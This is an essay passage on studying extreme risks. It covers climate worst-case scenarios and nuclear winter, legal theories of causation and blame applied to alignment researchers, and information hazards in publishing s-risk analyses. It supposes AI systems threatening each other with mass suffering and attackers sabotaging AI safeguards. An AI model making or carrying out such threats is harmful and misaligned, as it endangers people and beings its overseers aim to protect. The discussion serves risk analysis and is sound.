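*Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022), a paper on catastrophic climate change, credits the idea of nuclear winter with galvanising public concern and disarmament efforts, but cites no source for this. The best evidence is probably Mikhail Gorbachev's remark in 2000 that the models had been a great stimulus to act. However, he was speaking long after the event, and the weak Soviet economy had given him another strong reason to cut weapons. The public was also worried before the nuclear winter study came out, as about a million people had marched against nuclear weapons in New York in June 1982.

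The study may have influenced one very important reader, but it apparently did little to change American nuclear planning. In 1985, Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, told Congress that the findings strengthened the case for deterrence and missile defence, which he already supported. *Reevaluating the Unthinkable*, from defensehub, summarises a 2024 report by the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory as arguing that the US national security community still neglects the risk.

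The National Academies, which advise the US government, produced the latest official assessment in June 2025 at Congress's request. Their committee ran no models and did not estimate how much any particular war would cool the planet. It found that many earlier studies had assumed tens of thousands of high-yield warheads, more than today's stockpiles could supply. Some had assumed that a country would fire its whole arsenal, when about half is more likely. The committee proposed four starting points for future work, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads. According to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*, the message at the launch was to focus less on extreme cases and more on the range of possible outcomes.

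*How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) reports that scientists still disagree about the size of the effect. Over forty years of work have not settled the question, although the physics of smoke and sunlight is fairly well understood. The National Academies attribute much of the remaining uncertainty to the fires and to human behaviour, including the choice of targets and how markets and governments would respond. A United Nations panel is due to give its own assessment in 2027.

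### The Climate Endgame exchange

Kemp and colleagues' case for studying worst-case climate change closely resembles the case for studying s-risks. They argued that the outcomes would be terrible, may be more likely than people assume, and are studied by few researchers. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, had found few estimates of the total damage from warming of 3 °C or more. In a review of 2,143 papers on climate and health, only 9 per cent had a dedicated discussion of more extreme effects such as famine or conflict. Kemp's team attributed this neglect to the focus on international targets of 1.5 and 2 °C, and to a scientific culture that avoids sounding alarmist.

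They also explained why planners would want this information. The best estimate is that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by about 3 °C, but they put the chance of more than 4.5 °C at 18 per cent. Damage can rise much faster than temperature. In the four main maize-growing regions, the yearly chance of losing over a tenth of production rises from 7 per cent at 2 °C of warming to 86 per cent at 4 °C. Some policies also look good on average but bad in extreme cases. Spraying particles into the stratosphere to reflect sunlight might make the typical outcome better than the warming it offsets, but temperatures would jump if something interrupted the spraying.

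Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022), in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, agreed that researchers should study such outcomes but denied that extreme scenarios were neglected. Two versions of the highest emissions path, by then widely considered implausible, accounted for about half the scenario mentions in the IPCC's recent reports on impacts. Burgess and colleagues preferred a high-end path with 2.1 to 3.5 °C of warming. Under the projections they cite, that warming would reduce world output in 2100 by 2 to 15 per cent, and most people would still be richer than today.

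They added that false alarms also harm people. Predictions of catastrophic overpopulation in the 1960s and 1970s contributed to forced sterilisation and to China's one-child policy, which they say caused up to 100 million coerced abortions. Their other examples are weaker. Sri Lanka's rash ban on synthetic fertiliser in 2021 came from concern about pollution, not from a forecast of collapse. They also cite a survey in which 45 per cent of young people said thoughts about climate change affected their daily lives, but it doesn't show how much of that distress comes from worst-case research.

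In their answer, Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Burgess et al*, pointed out that counting emissions scenarios doesn't measure research on catastrophe. An emissions path describes what people put into the air. Whether a catastrophe follows also depends on how the planet responds, what the warming damages, how fragile societies are and how people react. Even if each of these five layers had a 99 per cent chance of going without disaster, they wrote, there would be a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe overall:

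1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9%.

The 99 per cent is an assumption, and the calculation also assumes that a failure in any one layer is enough to cause a catastrophe. If all five had to fail, the same figures would give 0.01⁵, or one in 10 billion. The truth is presumably somewhere between, since an extreme response by the planet might be enough on its own, while moderate warming would do the most harm in countries that were already unstable. Anyone who estimates an s-risk from a list of conditions must also decide whether any one condition is enough or all are required, and that choice can affect the result far more than the individual numbers.

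On the danger of coercive policies, Kemp's team replied that understanding an extreme risk doesn't automatically support dictatorial responses. They gave the modelling of nuclear winter as their example, again without a source. The other side's historical example, the population forecasts, differs in that the forecasts turned out to be wrong, and governments had acted on them before anyone could know that.

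### When a worst case becomes the forecast

The highest emissions path, RCP8.5, dates from 2011. It assumes that carbon dioxide emissions triple by 2100 and coal use rises fivefold. Hausfather, Peters and Forster explain in *On the death of RCP8.5* that its developers chose it to represent the high end, around the 90th percentile, of the scenarios without climate policy then available. Others had much lower emissions. Many people nevertheless came to describe RCP8.5 as "business as usual", meaning what would happen if nobody acted.

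Hausfather and colleagues partly blame poor communication between the energy researchers who built the scenario and the climate scientists who used it. The climate scientists had a sound reason to use it, because strong warming makes effects easier to detect in a simulation. But a reader who sees only the resulting study of floods or crop yields may never learn that it was based on an extreme case, and readers prone to probability neglect are even less likely to ask whether it was.

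The mistake changes the apparent benefit of climate policy, as these approximate figures from Hausfather and colleagues show.

| Emissions path | Warming by 2100 |
|---|---|
| RCP8.5 | 4.5 °C |
| Average of the futures without climate policy | 3.5 °C |
| New high path (governments repeal policies, clean energy slows) | 3.3 °C |
| New medium path (current policies) | 2.8 °C |

Someone who uses RCP8.5 as their baseline will credit policy and technology with preventing 1.7 °C of warming, compared with 0.7 °C if they start from the average. Similarly, someone who uses the worst s-risk scenario as their baseline will overestimate how much suffering a project prevents, even if they are right about the proportion of the risk it removes.

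In April 2026, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues set out the scenarios for the next IPCC report in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*. They dropped the old highest-emissions path as implausible, citing cheaper renewable energy, climate policy and recent emissions. Burgess and his co-authors had been right about that path, but Kemp's team had also been right that dropping it wouldn't rule out severe warming. The medium path still has about a 2 per cent chance of 4 °C or more of warming by 2100. The World Climate Research Programme (WCRP), which coordinates the models, says in its *CMIP7 scenarios explainer* that the new high path could also exceed 4 °C.

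After the change, President Trump posted that the UN's climate committee had admitted its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!". Gavin (2026), in *Scenarios, schmenarios*, a post on a climate science blog, called such accounts a bad-faith version of a routine update. But some critics of RCP8.5 want climate action. One is the energy analyst Michael Liebreich, whose complaint that the scenario was implausible from the start is reprinted by Revkin in *The Old Worst-Case CO₂ Emissions Track Has Long Been History*. Liebreich counted 105,000 papers that mention RCP8.5 and thinks perhaps most use it inappropriately. The Week's *The worst-case climate scenario just got better* reports that the use of RCP8.5 helped sceptics make their case, but repeats the original mistake by introducing it as the "business-as-usual" model.

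This is some evidence that extreme scenarios can damage a field's credibility. It doesn't show how many people changed their minds, and Trump opposed climate policy anyway. The damage seems to have come more from treating the extreme case as the expected one than from studying it.

### What carries over to AI

RCP8.5's developers could say roughly where it stood among the alternatives, and later measurements of emissions and energy prices let critics show that the world was departing from it. Even so, it remained in heavy use for fifteen years. No s-risk scenario has these advantages. Nobody knows where a scenario in which AI systems carry out threats against each other would rank among the alternatives, and nobody takes a yearly measurement that would show it becoming less likely. Researchers who publish such a scenario could partly make up for this by publishing milder ones beside it and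 saying in advance what would make them withdraw it, such as a binding agreement between the main AI companies on how their systems bargain.

Forecasting a pathway's early steps, one of the earlier ideas for checking s-risk models, can also give false reassurance. Kemp and colleagues noted in 2022 that RCP8.5 was the pathway closest to total emissions so far, but its later decades depended on growth in coal use that didn't happen.

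Physical evidence is the part of this work that carries over least to s-risk research. Climate models have to reproduce measured temperatures. Nuclear winter researchers can study volcanic eruptions and large forest fires, such as the 2017 Canadian fires, where satellites tracked smoke rising into the stratosphere. The uncertain steps in most s-risk pathways are decisions by people or machines, which resemble the parts of the nuclear problem that remain hardest to predict. AI researchers have one advantage in that they can experiment on the systems themselves, whereas nobody can start a small nuclear war to study the fires. A laboratory can train a model under conditions that might make it spiteful and measure the result, at least for present models.

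They could also copy the model intercomparison project, a method the National Academies recommend for studying nuclear war, in which several teams run their models on the same inputs. The committee suggests giving each stage a fixed range of inputs, so that errors from earlier stages don't hide errors in the next model. If several teams analysed an s-risk proposal separately, as suggested earlier, they could also take it one step at a time. For example, every team could assume that two AI systems have failed to reach a bargain, and estimate only how often one would carry out a threat.

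## How causing an outcome differs from being responsible for it

Alignment researchers could easily take Brian Tomasik's near-miss argument, from his essay on the Reducing Suffering website, as an accusation. If he is right, people who entered the field to prevent a catastrophe may be raising the chance of one worse than extinction.

But Tomasik's argument is only about causal contribution, which is the difference an act or event made to whether an outcome occurred. Moral responsibility means being properly open to praise or blame for the outcome, and it also depends on people's knowledge, control, intentions and duties. The argument doesn't settle these questions, so blaming the researchers would require extra premises, for instance that they knew about the danger and could have reduced it without much sacrifice. That might be true of some researchers and false of others, and a model of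 near misses can't be used to distinguish them.

### What makes something a cause

Courts often have to decide both who caused a harm and who should answer for it, so legal theory is a good source of definitions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* describes the but-for test as the usual starting point in English-speaking countries. Courts applying this test ask whether the harm would have happened if the defendant had not acted. A pathway analyst asks much the same question about each step in a chain.

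The test counts far too many things as causes. England's defeat of the Spanish Armada probably depended on oxygen in the air, timber in Scotland and Henry VIII's obesity. A near-miss catastrophe might depend on alignment research, but it would also depend on the company's investors, its chip suppliers and many people who had improved machine learning. People can therefore infer very little about their conduct from the fact that their work would be a cause in this sense.

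It can also be unclear which alternative to compare an act with. Suppose someone destroys the life preserver on a boat and a sailor later drowns. To judge whether the act caused the death, we imagine the voyage without that act, but heavy seas might have destroyed the life preserver anyway, or nobody might have thrown it in time. Similarly, a world without alignment research might be one where companies release badly misaligned systems, or one where they delay because they can't control what they are building. The same research could make vast suffering less likely than in the first world and more likely than in the second. Anyone who claims that alignment research causes near misses should say which world they are comparing with.

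The but-for test also misses some obvious causes. Suppose two attackers independently sabotage an AI system's safeguards at the same moment, and either attack alone would have been enough to cause a disaster. The disaster would still have happened if only one of them had attacked, so by the but-for test neither caused it. Courts reject this conclusion. Legal theorists have repaired the test by asking whether an act was a necessary element of a sufficient set of conditions (NESS). One attack, combined with everything else the disaster needed, such as a powerful system and nobody watching it, is sufficient for the disaster even if the other attack is left out. Without that attack, the remaining conditions are not sufficient, so it is a cause, and the same reasoning shows that the other attack is too. If one attack had disabled the safeguards before the other arrived, only the earlier attack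 would be a cause, because there would have been no working safeguards left for the later one to disable.

*Causation in the Law*, an essay on the website of the legal philosopher John Gardner, asks whether this repair counts too many things as causes. Suppose a dealer sells a gun to a killer who could have used another one. The sale made no difference to whether the victim died, but it counts as a cause under the repaired test. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, whose classic book has the same title, were reluctant to treat this kind of help as a straightforward cause. A company is in a similar position if it releases a dangerous capability because a competitor was about to release it anyway. The company may be right that it made no difference, but under the repaired test it would still be a cause of what followed.

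Courts usually don't hold a person liable for an act that lowered the chance of a harm, even if the particular harm that occurred would not have happened without the act. By analogy, suppose alignment research reduced the total chance of mass suffering, but the disaster that happened came from a nearly aligned system. A court that followed this rule would not hold the researchers liable. The rule would not protect them if their work had raised that chance, as it did in one version of the earlier near-miss table.

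### Degrees of responsibility and blame

A yes-or-no test can't distinguish someone whose act was decisive from someone who was one of many. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, proposed a measure that can. They count the fewest other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on the act, and call this number k. The act's degree of responsibility is

1 / (k + 1),

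or 0 if the act was not a cause at all. They use "responsibility" in a technical sense without moral judgement, and suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name.

In an election that a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so each voter has a degree of responsibility of 1/6. If the result is 6 to 5, each vote for the winner is already decisive, so each of those voters has a degree of 1. With the two attackers, removing one attack makes the disaster depend on the other, so each attacker has a degree of 1/2. A development team whose design choice was necessary for the disaster has a degree of 1, whether or not anyone on the team could have known.

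Suppose ten alignment laboratories publish their techniques, and someone could use the work of any six to build a nearly aligned system that causes a catastrophe. Four laboratories would have to withdraw their work before the work of each remaining laboratory became necessary for the catastrophe, so each laboratory's degree of responsibility is 1/5. If only six had published, each would have a degree of 1.

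Degrees of responsibility don't have to add up to a fixed total. If six laboratories each have a degree of 1, the total is 6, and a degree of 1/2 doesn't make an attacker half guilty. American courts generally don't reduce one wrongdoer's responsibility because another also caused the injury. Chockler and Halpern imagine that Suzy and Billy throw stones that hit Ned's $100 bottle at the same instant. Either stone alone would have broken it. Under that rule, Ned can recover the whole $100 from Suzy if Billy has no money.

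The degree of responsibility also depends on how the analyst builds the model. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw stones at a bottle, and Suzy's hits first. A model that records only who threw and whether the bottle broke counts both throws as causes and gives each person a degree of 1/2. A model that also records which stone hit gives Billy 0. It gives Suzy 1 if the analyst allows an imaginary case in which Billy throws and misses, even though he is a perfect shot, and 1/2 if not.

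Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, considers it an advantage that causal judgments depend on the chosen model, because this makes people argue about which model best describes the world. He points out that a model with no variable for smoking cannot show that smoking caused a patient's cancer. Similarly, an analyst whose model of a near miss includes alignment research but omits commercial pressure can identify the research as a cause but not the pressure. Researchers who feel singled out may therefore have a fair complaint, which the analyst should answer by adding the missing causes to the model.

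Chockler and Halpern's measure of blame accounts for what the agent believed. They list the situations the agent considered possible before acting, multiply the probability of each by the degree of responsibility the act would have in it, and add up the results. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner. Only one rifle has a live bullet, and nobody knows which. The marksman who fired the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

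Now take the team whose design choice turned out to be necessary for a disaster. If the team reasonably gave the pathway a 1 per cent chance beforehand, its degree of blame is

0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0 = 0.01.

Suppose the team also believed that in half of the bad cases a rival would independently make the same fatal choice at the same time. Its degree of responsibility in those cases would be only 1/2, so its degree of blame would fall to

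0.005 × 1 + 0.005 × 0.5 = 0.0075.

The answer can change a great deal if people use what they learn after the event. In another of Chockler and Halpern's examples, spraying insecticide on a cornfield raises the chance of catching a cold from 20 to 30 per cent. Joe sprays his field and Glenn catches a cold. Of every 30 people who catch a cold after spraying, 20 would have caught one anyway, so there is a one in three chance that the spraying made the difference to Glenn. Before Joe sprayed, that chance was only one in ten. In the earlier near-miss table, the research raised the chance of a nearly aligned AI in the same proportion, from 2 to 3 per cent. Once such a system existed, there would be at least a one in three chance that the research had made the difference. People judging the researchers after a disaster would therefore tend to blame them much more, unless they deliberately considered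 only what the researchers could have known at the time.

### What the scores leave out

In defining responsibility and blame, Chockler and Halpern deliberately left out the agent's intentions and available alternatives, though they think a moral judgement needs both. They say that President Truman was, by their definitions, partly responsible and to blame for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. But deciding whether he acted wrongly also requires considering what else he could have done and what would have happened as a result.

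The invented cases in this table show how much the scores leave out. In each one, a disaster happened that would not have happened if the person or team had behaved differently.

| Case | Degree of responsibility | Degree of blame | What the scores omit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A team accepts a 1% risk because its project will probably prevent a greater danger | 1 | 0.01 | Justification |
| A saboteur wants the disaster and gives the sabotage a 1% chance of working | 1 | 0.01 | Intention |
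| A safety officer ignores an alarm that has a 1% chance of being real | 1 | 0.01 | Duty |
| An engineer with a gun to his head disables a safeguard, knowing what will follow | 1 | 1 | Control |

The well-meaning team and the saboteur have identical scores. A visitor who ignored the same alarm would have the same scores as the safety officer, although only the officer had the job of responding. The engineer has the highest degree of blame in the table, but most people would probably blame him less than the saboteur.

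The formulas also treat large and small contributions alike. In one of Chockler and Halpern's examples, one person dumps 900 pounds of rubbish on a porch and another dumps 100. The porch can hold only 999 pounds, so it collapses. Chockler and Halpern think many people would hold the person who dumped 900 pounds more responsible, and they suggest weighting the contributions to allow for this.

Even so, the scores can help two people work out why they disagree. A critic and an alignment researcher might differ over how much difference the research made, how likely the danger seemed beforehand, or whether the expected benefits justified the risk. More evidence could help answer the first two questions, but the third is partly moral.

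### Threats and the people who carry them out

Many s-risk pathways involve someone who deliberately does harm. In law, such a person can "break the causal chain" between an earlier act and the harm. Hart and Honoré describe a man who throws a lighted cigarette into bracken near a forest and starts a fire. As it is dying out, a passer-by deliberately pours oil on it, and the forest burns down. They say that only the passer-by caused the forest fire.

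Chockler and Halpern think the cigarette was not a cause if the passer-by would have started a fire anyway, but was a cause if he acted only because he saw the first man's fire. In the second case, they give the first man a degree of responsibility of 1/2, although their own formula seems to give 1 if the forest would have survived without the cigarette.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the conditions under which a later person's act breaks the causal chain between an earlier person's act and a harm. The later person must contribute significantly to the harm, have a motive that the earlier person did not supply, and be seriously at fault, usually by intending the harm. They must also act voluntarily and without coercion, and be a responsible agent, which excludes very young children and people who are insane or very drunk.

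Suppose one AI system refuses another's demand, and the second system carries out its threat to create suffering. The refusal is a causal condition of the harm, because the threatener would not have acted if the first system had complied. But the threatener acts later, on purpose and without coercion. The refusal doesn't seem to have supplied the motive either, because the threatener chose to make the harm depend on a refusal before the first system had decided anything.

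It is less clear whether an AI system is a responsible agent. If it is more like a machine, it can't break the chain of causation, and the question becomes what the people who built and deployed it did. The essay on Gardner's website explains that the law also sometimes holds people responsible for harm done by a machine or animal they own or control, even if they did not contribute to causing it. The threatener's developers could not excuse themselves just by saying that the system had made its own decision.

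In a typical near miss, nobody deliberately turns the system against people, so alignment researchers can't escape blame by pointing to an intervening wrongdoer. Whether they are blameless depends on what they knew, what they intended and how careful they were.

The philosopher Bernard Williams drew a similar distinction between what people do and what others do as a result, in *Utilitarianism: For and Against*, a 1973 book he wrote with J. J. C. Smart. In his example, a traveller called Jim finds soldiers about to shoot twenty captives. If Jim shoots one of them, their captain will free the rest. If he refuses, a soldier called Pedro will shoot all twenty. Williams argued that people who judge acts only by their consequences have to accept negative responsibility, which means they are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do themselves. He objected that Jim's refusal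 doesn't make Pedro shoot, and that the captain would be lying if he told Jim "you leave me with no alternative". Pedro has his own aims, and the refusal only leaves him an opportunity to pursue them.

This doesn't settle what Jim should do. Williams thought the utilitarian was probably right that Jim should shoot, but he didn't think the answer was obvious. He also asked how much it matters that the people at risk are standing there, rather than being hypothetical or in the future, as most victims of an s-risk would be. Likewise, if the developers of a threatened system were right that the threatener alone would be inflicting the harm, they would still have to decide whether to risk refusing. Even someone who cares only about consequences has a reason not to blame people who refuse, because blaming them makes threats work better, which leads more people to make them.

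Williams's other case is closer to the situation of people who work at AI companies. George, an unemployed chemist with a young family, can get a job at a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. He opposes such weapons, but if he declines, the job will go to someone who would pursue the research more eagerly. A utilitarian would tell him to accept. Williams thought this was wrong, since George would have to set aside a deep conviction just because of what someone else would do. George might slow the research by taking the job, but he could still be a cause of whatever the laboratory produced with his help. A safety researcher considering joining a reckless company faces a similar choice. For someone who agrees with Williams, evidence that joining would reduce the overall danger may not settle the question.

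### Why people hear an accusation

The philosopher Joel Feinberg described several reasons people pick out one condition as "the" cause of something. They may want to explain an unusual event, find something they can change, or mark a person as being at fault. Alicke (1992), in *Culpable Causation*, calls these the lantern, the handle and the stain. Pathway analysts mainly want to find something they can change. When they name alignment research as a cause of near misses, they may only mean that it is a good place to add a safeguard, but a reader may think they are looking for someone to blame.

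Alicke tested how far blame affects judgements about causes. He gave 174 psychology students a story about John, who was driving at about 40 miles an hour in a 30 mph zone when he hit another car and injured its driver. In half of the stories John was hurrying home to hide an anniversary present from his parents, and in the other half to hide a vial of cocaine. Each story also included another possible cause: oil on the road, a branch that covered a stop sign, or a second driver who ignored a stop sign. The students then completed the sentence "The primary cause of this accident was".

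Students read stories in which a driver named John had a crash while hurrying to hide something. When he was hiding a present, 43 of 87 students named him as the primary cause. When he was hiding cocaine, 69 of 87 did, although his reason for hurrying made no difference to his speed or his brakes. Even when the other driver had run a stop sign, changing the present to cocaine raised the number who named John from 8 of 29 to 17 of 29.

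The students also rated how far John was a cause of the accident, from 0 to 10, and the average rose only from 5.7 to 6.5. Asking for a single primary cause may have exaggerated the effect, since a small change in how strong two causes seem can change which one ranks first. In another of Alicke's experiments, whether a factor was necessary or sufficient also affected the answers, so people pay attention to the facts too. Someone writing about an s-risk might reduce the problem by listing several causes without asking which was the main one.

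In *Causal judgment and moral judgment* (2008), Knobe and Fraser found a similar effect in a much less serious case. A receptionist keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them but professors may not, and she has repeatedly sent reminders of this rule. One morning a professor and an assistant each take a pen. Later the receptionist needs to write down an important message and finds no pens left. Participants agreed much more strongly that the professor had caused the problem than that the assistant had, even though she would have had a pen if either of them had left theirs on the desk.

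Knobe and Fraser concluded that moral judgements directly affect judgements about causes. Other researchers think that when someone breaks a rule, people are more likely to imagine what would have happened if that person had followed it. *Two types of typicality* argues that people who say someone "caused" an outcome usually mean something closer to "was responsible for it". On this view, the participants may have known that both pens mattered equally and used "caused" to say who was at fault.

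If the word "causes" leads readers to blame alignment researchers, then writing "near misses would be rarer without alignment research" instead of "alignment research causes near misses" should help. Rewording would help less if moral judgement changes how people see the causes themselves. Researchers could test this by giving people the same figures in both wordings and asking how much they blame alignment researchers.

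The order in which people learn the facts may matter too. Cushman (2008) found that people judge whether an act is wrong mainly by the agent's mental state, but base blame and punishment on both the mental state and the agent's causal link to the harm. He proposed that people use two separate processes. One starts with the action and examines the agent's mental state, and the other starts with a harm and looks for whoever caused it. An analyst who describes immense suffering and then works backwards to the people who contributed invites readers to look for a culprit. Starting with what those people were trying to do might reduce this, though Cushman's results don't show that.

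*Causal superseding* reports that how much people see someone as a cause also depends partly on whether others involved acted wrongly. In Alicke's study, John's average rating as a cause was 3.9 when the other driver had run the stop sign, compared with over 7 when the story mentioned oil or a branch. Readers have an obvious person to blame when a pathway involves a dictator or an extortionist, but in a near miss the only people involved may be well-meaning researchers.

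Some legal scholars would say that readers are right to hear blame in a causal claim. Wex Malone argued in the 1950s that calling something "the cause" of a harm was just another way of saying who was responsible for it. This is plausible when people choose one cause from many. In an example from Hart and Honoré, a woman says that parsnips gave her husband indigestion, while his doctor says it was his stomach ulcer. Both may be right for their own purposes. But whether he would have had indigestion without the parsnips doesn't depend on anyone's purposes, and the couple could test this by leaving parsnips out of his meals.

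### Looking for causes without assigning fault

Aviation rules separate the question of what caused an accident from the question of who is responsible for it. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on international civil aviation, the sole objective of an accident investigation is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. US federal law bars people from using the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. Courts can still decide who was at fault, but they must use other evidence.

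On 1 July 2002, a passenger jet and a cargo plane collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing 71 people. The air traffic controller had told the passenger jet's crew to descend while their automatic collision-warning system was signalling them to climb. A search for someone to blame could have ended with the controller, but the German investigators also listed inconsistent international rules on how to use such warnings, and the control company's practice of letting one controller work alone at night while a colleague rested. Each finding identified something people could change. In February 2004, a few months before the investigators published their report, a man who had lost his wife and children in the crash killed the controller. In 2007, a Swiss court convicted four of the company's employees over the deaths.

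It should be easier to avoid blaming anyone when studying an s-risk, because the disaster has not happened and there is nobody to punish. The analyst can ask who could most easily make each step safer. Some legal economists similarly argue that liability should fall on whoever could prevent the harm at the lowest cost, even if someone else caused it. An alignment team may be in the best position to check that a goal can't change sign, even if most of the danger comes from pressure to release the system quickly. Asking the team to add the check doesn't imply that it has done anything wrong.

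Accident investigators also have advantages that someone writing an s-risk analysis lacks. They can examine wreckage and flight recorders, and the law limits what other people can do with their reports. An s-risk writer can say they are accusing nobody, but can't stop a journalist or a rival company from using the analysis as an accusation.

### When ignoring a known pathway becomes a fault

Ignorance is a weaker excuse when someone had good reason to look. Chockler and Halpern imagine a doctor whose patient dies from a drug that is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. If the doctor didn't know about this danger, his degree of blame is 0 when we judge him by what he actually believed. But a lawyer might argue that he should have known, because the medical literature described the danger, and that he should have checked the patient's blood pressure. His degree of blame is high if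 we judge him by what he should have believed.

Judging a team only by its own beliefs would reward it for refusing to read evidence. Suppose the team that gave its pathway a 1 per cent chance receives a careful analysis that supports 20 per cent. If it accepts the analysis and goes ahead anyway, its degree of blame rises from 0.01 to 0.2. If it refuses to read the analysis and goes ahead, its degree of blame is still 0.01 when measured by its own beliefs, but 0.2 when measured by what it should have believed.

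People who learn of a pathway to extreme suffering have different duties to act. English-speaking legal systems rarely hold people liable for failing to prevent harm, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes exceptions for people who have a special status, have undertaken to help, or created the danger. By analogy, the developers of a dangerous AI system have a strong duty because they created the danger, and safety staff have one because they took on the job of preventing harm. A reader with no connection to the company that built the system has a much weaker duty, if any.

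Williams left open how far people must go in looking for harm they could prevent. Publishing a pathway to harm can't create a duty by itself, or anyone could impose obligations on AI companies by inventing disasters. The analysis has to be good enough to change a reasonable person's estimate of the risk, and many s-risk analyses probably aren't. But the duty also depends on how much the response would require. Given a fairly weak argument, a team might have a duty to spend an afternoon checking that a reward signal can't change sign, but not to give up a research programme.

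Someone who ignores a warning may not be responsible for every harm that follows. Under one legal test, people are liable for carelessness only if the harm comes from the risk that made their act careless. Dropping a can of nitroglycerin is careless because it might explode. If the can instead cuts a man's toe and he bleeds to death, the person who dropped it is not liable for the death. Similarly, a team that ignored a warning about reversed goals would be at fault if a reversed goal caused a disaster, but under this test that neglect would not make it liable for a disaster of a completely different kind.

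Knowledge can also make someone seem more like a cause of an outcome. In research that Elizabeth Gilbert describes, participants rated a character called Julia as more of a cause when she had relevant knowledge. They imagined ways of preventing the outcome that seemed more within her control, which helped predict the higher ratings. A company that investigates how its system could cause suffering may therefore attract more blame after a disaster than one that never looked. Judging both companies by what they should have known would reduce this unfairness, but only for dangers that a reasonable search would have found.

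US aviation regulators deal with a similar problem by protecting pilots who report their own mistakes. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation to a NASA-run system within ten days, regulators generally don't impose a penalty, provided that no crime or accident was involved and the pilot has a good recent record. AI regulators could likewise protect companies that report a dangerous pathway and take reasonable steps to block it.

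An alignment researcher who considers Tomasik's argument and continues working because the work seems to reduce the total danger has taken the warning seriously, even if that judgement later turns out to be wrong. But an engineer in charge of the reward code would be at fault if they refused to check it because checking would feel like admitting guilt.

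## Whether publishing the analysis adds to the danger

A company can't block a dangerous pathway that nobody has told it about. But if researchers publish a description, people who might want to cause the outcome can read it too, and AI developers may later train a model on the text. Some researchers therefore share their work only with trusted colleagues, while others think this caution does more harm than good.

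### How true information can do harm

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. The paper lists about thirty kinds, three of which matter most for s-risk research.

An idea hazard is a general idea that is dangerous even without the details. Once physicists had the idea of using nuclear fission to make a bomb, a capable team could work out the details. A possible s-risk equivalent is Yudkowsky's observation that the most effective threat against an AI system is the outcome its goals rate lowest. An extortionist who understood this would know to look for that outcome.

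An attention hazard can arise even when the idea is already public. Someone who wants to do harm has many methods to choose from, and experts who keep discussing one of them narrow the search. In Bostrom's example, a country talks mainly about defending itself against viruses, so its enemies can infer that viruses are a promising weapon. He adds that the better defenders are at finding their own weakest points, the more useful their conclusions are to an attacker. Pathway analysis has this problem because identifying the one safeguard that would prevent a disaster also shows an attacker what to disable.

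The remaining danger is to the reader. A vivid description can set off mental reactions that a dry account of the same event would not. Bostrom calls this an evocation hazard. This kind of harm requires no attacker, and it can happen even if the outcome described is impossible.

Bostrom's definition covers only true information, and many s-risk models may be false. Someone who thinks these models are too speculative to guide prevention should also doubt that they would help an attacker much. That doubt applies somewhat less to attackers, though, because they need only one route that works and can try to create the conditions for it, while defenders have to worry about every route.

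### The argument for open discussion

*ASI Already Knows About Torture*, a December 2025 EA Forum post by Kat Woods, argues that the benefits of openly discussing threats of mass suffering are much larger than the small danger that doing so might "give an ASI ideas". An ASI, or artificial superintelligence, is an AI far more capable than any human.

She thinks ordinary threats would nearly always work better. If someone told the American president that 10⁵⁰ simulated beings would be tortured unless he obeyed, he would think the person was crazy and go back to work. Even a philosopher who cares about simulated beings also cares about their family, career and reputation, and these are easier to threaten.

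Woods also argues that a superintelligence wouldn't need the idea from us, and she compares the worry to a snail's fear of giving humans ideas about slime. The superintelligence would have read the whole internet. Religions were threatening people with eternal torment thousands of years ago, and drug cartels and authoritarian governments already threaten to torture their victims' relatives.

Finally, she doubts that a small, closed circle will solve a problem this complex. Even if s-risk research had made great progress, which in her view it hasn't, she would not want the future to depend on the judgement of a few researchers.

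The point about the president is the weakest. Most of the s-risk literature is about threats between AI systems, and a system whose goals give great weight to suffering might take such a threat very seriously. For this reason, Sotala and Gloor warned against giving an AI the fallback goal of reducing suffering. The point about the president also counts against some of the research Woods wants to encourage. If ordinary threats are nearly always better, threats of mass suffering are unlikely, and people have less reason to study them.

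Her point about superintelligence is much stronger, but a human extortionist or an AI system somewhat short of superintelligence might still learn something from a good analysis. Published text might also affect a reader's inclination to do something, even if the reader already knew it was possible.

### The cautious reply

A commenter on the post agreed that the arguments had merit but said they weren't new and had plausible counterarguments. The commenter couldn't tell whether more openness would do good or harm overall, and recommended roughly the present level of caution, with perhaps a little more in some respects and a little less in others.

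Most of the comment was about procedure. The commenter said that people who doubt a supposed hazard should discuss their doubts privately and thoroughly with those who are more worried. If they still disagree, they should find out how opinions are distributed before deciding to publish. The commenter suggested that Woods withdraw the post if she hadn't done this, because holding back a text is much easier than recalling it. Woods answered that she had already spoken to several people in private and had heard nothing that changed her mind, and she invited further counterarguments.

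None appeared below the post, and the comment gives a reason to expect this. A cautious person may be unable to explain in public why an idea is dangerous without describing it, so public debate will tend to make caution look less well supported than it is. This is a fair point, but it also makes the cautious position very hard to test, because readers can't tell whether a withheld argument is excellent or poor. The best available evidence would be a report from former sceptics who changed their minds after hearing the private arguments.

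The post probably did little to spread the idea. The EA Forum's *S-risk* page lists it with 2 points and 2 comments, while several other posts there have over a hundred points.

### When any one person can publish

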